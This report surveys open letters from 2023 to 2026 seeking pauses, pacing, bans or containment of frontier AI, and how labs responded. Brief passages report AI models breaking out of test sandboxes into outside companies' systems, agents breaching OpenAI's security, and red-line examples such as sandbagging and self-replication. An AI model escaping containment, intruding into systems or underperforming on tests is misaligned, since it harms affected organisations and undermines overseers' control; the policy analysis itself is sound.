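# Open letters for restricting frontier AI, and how AI companies have responded

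## What the letters try to restrict, and the ways a company can respond

An open letter is a text that its signers publish under their own names and address to a government, a company or an industry. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, AI companies and their employees have used open letters to argue over whether developers should stop or slow work on the most capable AI systems, test them before release, or keep them from public download. The letters have no legal force. They show publicly who supports each position, and the companies that build the systems have to decide whether to sign.

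The letters concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (the owner of Elon Musk's xAI). People in the field call these companies labs. The frontier moves quickly. The first large letter, in March 2023, set its limit at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and current systems are substantially more powerful, as the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes.

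Training a model produces weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model is closed if the lab keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. It is open-weight if the lab posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source". Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

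### The stages at which a limit can fall

The first activity the letters try to restrict is training. A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing models above some level of capability, and a lab can pause alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach by the company's own AI agents in July 2026 forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a new model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

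Pacing is a wider idea. It means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, which can mean slowing it without halting it. The term became common through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by lab employees who want the means of setting that speed to exist before anyone has to use them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi lists the choice of "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" as one of the decisions that let so many people sign.

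Companies can put a finished model to work internally before they release it. Developers already use AI systems this way to automate major parts of safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). When AI systems design and train their successors, researchers call this automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement if the successors then repeat the process. The Business Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. A rule that covered only the release of models would not restrict this internal use.

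Restricted release means giving a model only to selected users, or in stages, instead of to everyone at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a detailed version with three tiers: general education, then development and research, then operational or autonomous use. Under this scheme, a developer cannot place a powerful system in the lowest tier by declaring an educational purpose, because measured capability overrides the declaration.

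When a lab offers general access through a service, everyone can use the model, but the lab can still refuse requests, close accounts, repair safeguards or take the model down. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios recounted in *Anthropic's lonely island*. Such an order could not have deleted the copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

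### Why nobody can take weights back

Publishing the weights is the last stage, and unlike the others, it cannot be reversed. Once people have copied the weights file to machines the developer cannot reach, those copies still run even if the developer deletes the original. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a lab can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

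Many of the controls on a closed model, such as request filters, usage logs and account bans, are also part of the service rather than the weights, so they don't apply to someone who runs the model at home. The refusals that the lab trained into the model remain in the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how people strip, compress and merge the released model and upload the results, which others then modify. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

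How dangerous this is depends on the model. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They leave loss of control over AI off their list of risks because they lack substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The property that worries critics also helps ordinary users, because an organisation with its own copy of a model can keep sensitive data on its premises and does not rely on a supplier to keep providing access.

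Still, an open-weight model can perform almost as well as a closed one in a dangerous field. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

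Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the main letter in defence of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Anthropic, which did not sign it, likewise wrote that published weights "cannot be withdrawn". The signers think prohibition is the wrong response to this risk. Anthropic does not want a ban either, but it does want mandatory pre-release testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

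### Letters for limits and letters against them

Some letters are about whether labs should develop stronger models at all, and how fast. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised the March 2023 letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures according to *Pause Advocacy*. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, until two conditions are met. AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signers above 50,000, and Fortune (2025) listed celebrities and faith leaders among them as well as AI scientists. *Pacing the Frontier* is also about development, although its signers want tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September 2026 five state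 lawmakers, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), also called on the labs to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*.

Letters about release accept that the model exists and try to restrict who may use it and after what checks. Letters that deal only with release are hard to find. The closest is probably an October 2026 letter, reported in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, in which 463 AI experts recommended that models with strong hacking abilities be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) by default. But that recommendation covers testing and development as well as deployment.

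Under a strict release rule, a lab could keep training models and using them in-house, while under a training pause it could keep selling or publishing the models it already had. Rules about publishing weights affect the firms that publish them but can leave labs that sell closed models untouched. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, therefore warn of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to burden their competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

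Some letters against limits concern closed models rather than open weights. In June 2026 a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, urged the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced model, because they thought defenders needed it more than attackers did. gmt8press' *Cybersecurity leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) summarises their case. A company can also back a letter against one limit and a letter that prepares for another. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and within days publicly supported pacing. The positions are compatible, since the first concerns the publication of weights and the second the speed of development.

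Several prominent letters don't fit neatly on either side. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, named a priority but proposed no particular limit. Signers of a later appeal urged the United Nations to set enforced controls by the end of 2026, according to *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*. Unions, churches and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Other letters concern how companies behave. In a letter covered by The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, former OpenAI employees accused AI companies of retaliating against staff who speak out. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees opposed looser limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees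 sign open letter*.

### What each response commits a company to

No response to an open letter is enforceable. Even the White House safety agreement that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined in September 2026 had no enforcement mechanism, according to the Russian-language report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). A company that takes a public position does risk looking inconsistent, because others can easily point out later conduct that contradicts it.

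A company stakes the most when it signs as an institution, because the signature commits the organisation and not just a person who works there. Microsoft listed more than 270 institutional signatures on the open-weights letter by 3 August 2026, including those of Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each of those companies would have to explain the inconsistency if it lobbied for a ban on open models. But the letter's requests are addressed to policymakers, and no signer committed to publishing the weights of its best model. Anthropic also signs as an institution when it agrees with the text. It joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an August 2026 letter on cyber defence, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* gives the letter's text.

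A chief executive's signature is harder to interpret. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his title beside his name. Because he directs the company, his view is good evidence of what it will do, but the signature is still his and not the company's. Chief executives can also make statements without signing anything. When Amodei published an essay on pacing in September 2026, Musk replied that he was right, and Altman agreed and added that OpenAI would commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Unlike Musk's reply and most signatures, Altman's post named something his company would do.

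Employees who sign an open letter commit only themselves. According to a rough count reproduced by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed *Pacing the Frontier*, with senior people well represented. Press accounts do not always distinguish employees from their company. Axios, for example, wrote that Anthropic had "joined" the petition, although only individuals signed it.

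Anthropic, as a company, endorsed the letter. An endorsement is a public statement of support, in the company's own words, for a letter it has not signed. Anthropic said directly that it supported the petition. OpenAI's statement, as thezvi quotes it, does not mention the letter. In it, OpenAI places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Most accounts count both statements as endorsements, but OpenAI's leaves the company much more freedom to decide what to do.

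A company that disagrees can refuse to sign and give reasons, or issue a counter-statement with its own proposals. Anthropic did both in response to the open-weights letter. It accepted much of the text, disputed the claims that openness necessarily helps safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders, and proposed three measures it preferred. Refusing in this way can commit a company to more than signing would. Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed", so it cannot easily object when a government wants to test Anthropic's models.

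Silence commits a company to nothing, and outsiders tend to read too much into it. thezvi noticed that SpaceX's AI staff were conspicuously missing from *Pacing the Frontier*, but Musk backed Amodei's essay less than two months later. Fortune (2026) counted 25 corporate signers of the open-weights letter at its launch, and Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, so a company missing on the first day may only have been slow to approve signing. In November 2026, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a "misanthropic statement" calling Anthropic reckless. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026), but missing one deadline is weak evidence of a policy of silence.

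### The main letters, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Letter and organiser or lead signers | Kind of signatory | Request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Researchers, technology leaders, public | Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | *Pause Advocacy* |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety | Researchers, public figures | Priority for reducing extinction risk | *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* |
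| June 2024 | Whistleblower letter, former OpenAI employees | Former lab staff | Protection for staff who raise concerns | The Verge |
| September 2025 | Red lines appeal to the United Nations | Scientists, some lab staff | Enforced global controls by the end of 2026 | *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech* |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Scientists, public figures, public | Conditional ban on superintelligence | AI Safety Newsletter |
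| Early 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Google and OpenAI staff | Firm limits on military use | TechRadar |
| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Civil-society, labour and faith groups | Humans in charge of AI | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| June 2026 | Letter on Anthropic's restricted model, Alex Stamos | Security specialists | An end to the restrictions | gmt8press |
| 24 July 2026 | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft and Nvidia | Companies and organisations | No premature restrictions on open models | Microsoft |
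| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Lab staff, one lab's chief executive | Tools for pacing automated AI development | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 27 August 2026 | Cyber defence letter, OpenAI and others | Companies | Collective action on cyber defence | OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | Joint statement, Alex Bores and four others | State lawmakers | A verifiable pacing framework among labs | Bores and colleagues |
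| October 2026 | Letter on containment | 463 AI experts | Air-gapping of cyber-capable models by default | dpa-AFX |
| November 2026 | "Misanthropic statement" | Researchers, executives, academics | Rejection of Anthropic's bid for power | The National |

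## What the letters ask for

Most of the letters are short and state their main demand in a sentence or two. To follow such a demand, a government or lab would have to know who must act, what triggers the limit, how anyone would check compliance and when the limit ends. The letters differ a good deal in how much of this they specify, and none specifies all of it.

### The requests

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) is the most precise of the letters about time. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers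 to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research, among other measures.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't specify who should do what.

In October 2023 another group, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international treaty. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), its main parts would be a worldwide cap on the computation used to train any one model, a joint AI safety research centre similar to CERN, and a commission to monitor compliance.

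Two letters in the autumn of 2025 called for bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, meaning flat bans on certain uses or behaviours of AI. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

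*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, of March 2026, is much broader. Its 33 principles include an off-switch for powerful systems, a ban on AI monopolies, and criminal penalties for some executives. One principle repeats the 2025 statement's superintelligence ban with slightly different wording, requiring a consensus that development *can* be done safely rather than that it *will* be. This condition is easier to meet, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists without trusting any company to use it.

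*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to back work across countries on technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the speed of automated AI development. The October 2026 letter followed a series of incidents in which models broke out of their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and into other organisations' systems. Its three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quotes in full, are that organisations should initially keep cyber-capable models off outside networks, that governments and experts should help set up an international body for containment standards, and that organisations must report containment failures to that body.

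| Letter | Who must act | What triggers the limit | How anyone would check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 pause letter, Future of Life Institute | All AI labs, or governments if labs don't agree | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Pause must be "public and verifiable"; no method given | After at least six months |
| May 2023 statement, Center for AI Safety | Nobody named | No limit proposed | Not applicable | Not applicable |
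| October 2023 treaty letter, PRWeb | Governments | Training computation above a global cap; no figure given | A compliance commission | Not stated |
| September 2025, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments | Crossing a red line; the lines are still to be chosen | "Robust enforcement mechanisms"; organisers suggest regulators and an international body | No end; limits due to start by the end of 2026 |
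| October 2025 superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | Nobody named | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | On scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Mainly AI companies, with lawmakers implied | Superintelligence, and several forbidden designs and practices | Independent oversight, testing, legal liability | Two conditions for superintelligence; no end for the rest |
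| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government | No limit proposed yet | Would depend on the tools requested | Not stated |
| October 2026 containment letter, dpa-AFX | Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models | A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Compulsory incident reports to an international body | When the body standardises safer ways to connect models |

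### Who has to act

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter addressed the labs first and treated governments as a fallback. The institute had some reason to expect the labs to listen, since OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The letter quotes this and adds, "That point is now." The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that only a very small pool of developers could train such systems, so the request affected few companies.

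Later letters mostly address governments, but the superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition without naming anyone to enact it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" and said it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" in the text, but it does make sense if the emphasis is on the conditions, because a lab that met them could go ahead.

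*Pacing the Frontier* makes its only request to the US government, although the effort it describes is international. Some signers would have preferred a different order of steps. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government gets involved.

The October 2026 letter is addressed to the widest group, because it covers organisations that test or deploy models as well as those that build them. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). A rule for developers alone might not have covered that partner. But "deploying" would also seem to cover anyone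 who runs a cyber-capable open-weight model on their own machines, and it is hard to see how an international body would find them all.

### What sets off the limit

The letter does not define what makes a system "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's FAQs suggest using a training run's total computation as a proxy, so that a pause would apply to runs above some threshold. This is practical because a lab can estimate the computation before a run starts. A limit tied to one model goes out of date quickly. The 2023 treaty letter avoided that problem by giving no figure and leaving negotiators to set one.

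The red lines campaign leaves even more open. Its organisers offer examples but endorse none of them, because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. Some examples concern uses of AI, such as giving a system authority to launch nuclear weapons, and others concern what a system can do, such as copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation. Some would also be easier to apply than others. An inspector could establish whether a state has given a machine launch authority, but it would be much harder to settle whether a system's powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels", which is another of the examples.

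Many of the people who signed the 2025 call had already signed a more specific statement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* points to a 2024 statement that called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The 2025 call was therefore probably vague on purpose, so that governments could work out the details.

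A ban on superintelligence has to apply before superintelligence exists. The statement's preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A lab could confirm that a model meets this description only after training it, when it would already have broken the ban. To work, the ban would need an earlier warning sign, such as a computation threshold or a set of abilities, and the statement includes neither.

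The Declaration rules out AI systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve", which is close to the automated AI research that labs are now pursuing. But if a human researcher approves each training run, a lab could argue that the improvement is not autonomous and the rule does not apply. *Pacing the Frontier* covers the same activity but calls for controlling its speed, and it does not specify what level of automation should prompt a slowdown.

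The October 2026 letter recommends isolating models by default if they can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Dawn Song, a Meta research executive who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in her comment that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show frontier agents can now do this with real software. If so, the recommendation covers most frontier models rather than a specialised few. For models that stay connected, InfoCom reports that the signers want developers to limit what each model may do according to how well anyone can predict its behaviour.

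### Checking compliance

The organisers of two of the letters use the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, as a model. The compliance commission in the 2023 treaty letter would play a similar role, and the red lines campaign imagines an impartial body that audits AI systems from any company or country. Under that body, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations. The campaign also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The convention is a more encouraging precedent for diplomacy than for inspection. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, but a model is a file that a lab can copy, and its dangerous abilities may show up only in the right test.

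The 2023 pause letter calls for a pause that outsiders can verify but does not explain how they would verify it. Three years later, its organiser, the Future of Life Institute (2026), carried a statement in its newsletter that a verifiable pause is "technically feasible and politically popular" and that lawmakers should act now. *Pacing the Frontier*, published the same summer, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. Both claims can be true, because verification tools may be feasible to build but not yet exist. Still, someone who thinks verification is mainly a matter of political will asks for a pause, while someone who thinks the tools are missing asks for work on those tools.

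The checks in the October 2026 letter depend on organisations reporting their own failures. The signers want these reports to be compulsory and eventually public. That would need legislation, and no US federal law specifically governs frontier AI models, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. An organisation also has to notice a failure before it can report it. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the companies affected learned of the intrusion from Anthropic, InfoCom reports. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Fortune (2026).

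The three recommendations would have the proposed body write standards and keep a record of failures, but they include no power to inspect or fine labs. Press reports make the body sound stronger than that. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* calls it a regulator, and CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signers want independent oversight because voluntary commitments are not enough.

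### When a limit ends

The pause letter asked for a pause of at least six months. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute concedes that the work the letter describes would "undoubtedly" take longer. It also responds to the worry about foreign competitors by arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. These points are in tension, because a pause long enough to finish the work might also be long enough for rivals to catch up. The institute did not explain what should happen after the first six months if the protocols were not ready.

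The superintelligence statement sets two conditions for lifting its ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, instead of an end date. This avoids an arbitrary deadline but raises the question of who decides whether the conditions are met. Polls could give some idea of public buy-in. The organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement against 5% for the status quo, according to thezvi. Scientific consensus is harder to establish because AI researchers disagree about whether current methods lead to superintelligence. A small group of respected dissenters could keep the ban in place for decades, or fail to keep it at all if others ignored them.

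The red lines call asks governments to have an agreement by the end of 2026 that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers suggest a much more modest route, in which the year ends with either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them. Even if governments had followed this route exactly, they would have missed the call's deadline, because treaties take time to negotiate.

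The October 2026 signers are more careful about how the restriction would end. Air-gapping is only the initial default, and the international body would standardise containment methods that allow more access, including to the internet. This gives developers a way out of the restriction and an incentive to fund containment research. But because the body does not yet exist, a lab that followed the advice today could not know how long the restriction would last.

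### Strong requests and wide support

The more specific a letter's demands are, the more reasons people have not to sign it. A scientist might fear a catastrophe from AI and still think that six months is the wrong length for a pause, or that computation is a poor measure of danger. Drafters can keep that scientist's support by leaving out the disputed demand, but then everyone who signs commits to less. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the May 2023 statement was deliberately short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely risks and the best solutions could all support it.

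The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed that sentence. None of them signed the red lines call, as Transformer noted, although some of their senior employees did. The call's demand for enforceable rules may be part of the reason, but so may the two years of commercial competition between the letters.

*Pacing the Frontier* is the clearest case of drafters weakening a letter so that more people would sign it. Its signers ask for the means to slow down but leave open whether anyone should use them. They warn that AI capabilities could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they do not describe what would happen then or mention extinction, engineered pandemics or war. thezvi, who would have gone further, thinks these omissions were skilful because they allowed people to sign if they thought it was time to prepare, even if they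 thought it too early to act and did not share any particular view of the risk.

The signers' comments suggest that he is right. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is racing towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems create ever better ones. He compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thinks it might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Sawyer would probably not have signed a letter that called for a slowdown, and Achiam might not have signed one with a detailed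 plan for governance.

Because the request is carefully limited, the more than one thousand signatures can't be read as votes for slowing down, though many people read them that way. CNN's headline was *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and thezvi complained that opponents also ignored the difference between preparing to intervene and intervening. A limited request seems to attract signers who would reject a stronger one, and news coverage then attributes the stronger request to them.

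The trade-off between the strength of a demand and the breadth of its support is easiest to see among people who have something to lose by signing. Counting signatures across all the letters would suggest that stronger demands attract more support, because two of the strongest, the 2023 pause and the superintelligence ban, have the longest lists. But both letters were open to the public. A retired professor or a worried parent gives up nothing by signing a call for a ban, whereas an employee of a frontier lab may have to defend the signature to a manager.

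Drafters have other ways to widen support. The signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, which helps explain how a text with so many demands drew both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, also backed the spirit of the principles but published its own statement with additional demands for workers. Tone can also matter. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, told TIME that he preferred the cautious optimism of an October 2023 statement on AI policy to the alarm of earlier letters.

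### The objection about present harms

Some of the strongest critics of the pause letter wanted more control over AI companies but thought the signers had picked the wrong harms. As TIME summarised it, progressives in the AI community argued that talk of an apocalyptic future distracted from the harm companies were already doing. The signers invited this response by asking whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace it, and by citing a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues as evidence of "profound risks". Bender and Gebru, who had written about problems such as bias in existing systems, publicly rejected the letter.

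The objection is stronger against the pause than against the rest of the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, a pause would not affect systems already on the market. A company whose existing model discriminated against job applicants could have kept selling it throughout the six months. Other requests in the letter, such as liability and independent audits, would have applied to that company. But those requests were left to policymakers with no timetable set, while the pause was the demand in the opening line.

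The institute replied that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to the environment. It called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because an organisation can care about both problems while directing the limited attention of politicians and journalists to only one.

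Hendrycks gave a similar reply for the May 2023 statement, writing that it covered both near-term and long-term risks. But the one-sentence statement mentions no risk from AI other than extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* did add that it was crucial to address harms people were already feeling. Geoff Schaefer, head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, thought the quarrel was unhelpful. In InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, he described two camps pitted against each other and called the statement both accurate and overly alarmist.

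Later letters did more to meet the objection. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly asked for three US policies to address current as well as future harms. The 2026 Declaration goes further. Alongside its ban on superintelligence, it would require developers to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and forbid companies to exploit children's emotional attachment to AI.

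The October 2026 letter is harder to dismiss as speculation, because the break-ins behind it had already happened. Their cause is still disputed. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to CNA. The signers partly agree. They call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, but they also want more research into making the models themselves predictable.

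## How a letter is organised, signed and checked

Organisers publish most open letters with many names already attached. By then they have settled the wording, approached the people whose names they most want and decided which signatures to accept as genuine. Those decisions affect how reliably a long list of names indicates support for the letter's request.

### Who starts a letter and who pays

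A web page with a sign-up form costs very little, so almost anyone can start a letter. The larger expenses are staff time to recruit and vet signers and, for some letters, an opinion poll. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff, which helps explain how it can run one letter after another.

The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute when it published the 2023 pause letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk also signed the letter, and some people accused him of trying to slow the competition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called this "quite hilarious" and said Musk did not help draft the letter. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, but the institute had worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, long before OpenAI had a lead, so the donation is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

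An organiser's money can also reach the outlets that cover its letters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute donates to the outlet's publisher.

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging both companies' leaders to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The organisers described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Their independence mattered to the signers, who were putting pressure on their own employers.

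For *Pacing the Frontier*, the organisers' independence is harder to judge. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* describes their role more loosely as support. Sneha Revanur founded Encode AI as a student in 2020, under the name Encode Justice, and it had already campaigned for AI regulation alongside the Future of Life Institute. Encode AI therefore began outside the labs, but it is an advocacy group with a position on regulation. At least one lab, OpenAI, was also involved in the drafting.

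The open-weights letter has the most obvious sponsors. Microsoft hosted it on its website, and Nvidia published a copy on its own. Both companies sell computing that people use to run open models, so they have an interest in the outcome.

### Who writes the text

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 pause letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. According to the institute, the other signers "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". They could accept or refuse the text but could not change it. This is probably unavoidable when a letter has many signers, but it means that a few early advisers have far more influence on what the letter asks for than everyone who signs later.

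The pause letter also relied on researchers its drafters had not recruited. It cited 12 pieces of research, and four of the experts cited expressed concerns to Reuters or in public posts. Besides Bender and Gebru, they included Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had written about how present-day AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war. Tegmark replied that citing researchers means claiming their support only for the sentence with the citation. This is normal in academic writing, but an open letter persuades partly by authority, and many readers will take a footnote as a sign of support. The organisers could have avoided most of the trouble by writing to the cited researchers first.

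The day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had been involved in writing it. Axios first reported that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes the help to OpenAI researchers. Researchers who suggested changes on their own account would have done what any early signer might do, but if the company did so, a lab that the proposed tools would one day restrain had a say in the wording of the request for them. Altman also had a reason to emphasise OpenAI's part, because the letter was getting favourable attention a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

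Some of the letter's wording may also come from Anthropic. In June 2026 the company had published research arguing, in Nolan's summary, that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace the acceleration of AI development. The letter's central complaint is almost the same, but this may be because people who work on the same problem use the same phrases.

In either case, *Pacing the Frontier* is better read as a text that senior people at the labs could accept than as an employee protest. That doesn't make the signatures insincere. The labs' involvement probably made the letter milder, and probably also helped the letter win statements of support from OpenAI and Anthropic within a day. The letter doesn't show what lab employees would ask for without their employers' input.

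### Recruiting the first names

Organisers usually approach well-known people first, because reporters name only a handful of signers and a hesitant researcher will find it easier to sign after a chief scientist than before one. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatures on its first day, so most of the recruiting had taken place in private. However, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Bloomberg had already reported that employees were circulating the petition.

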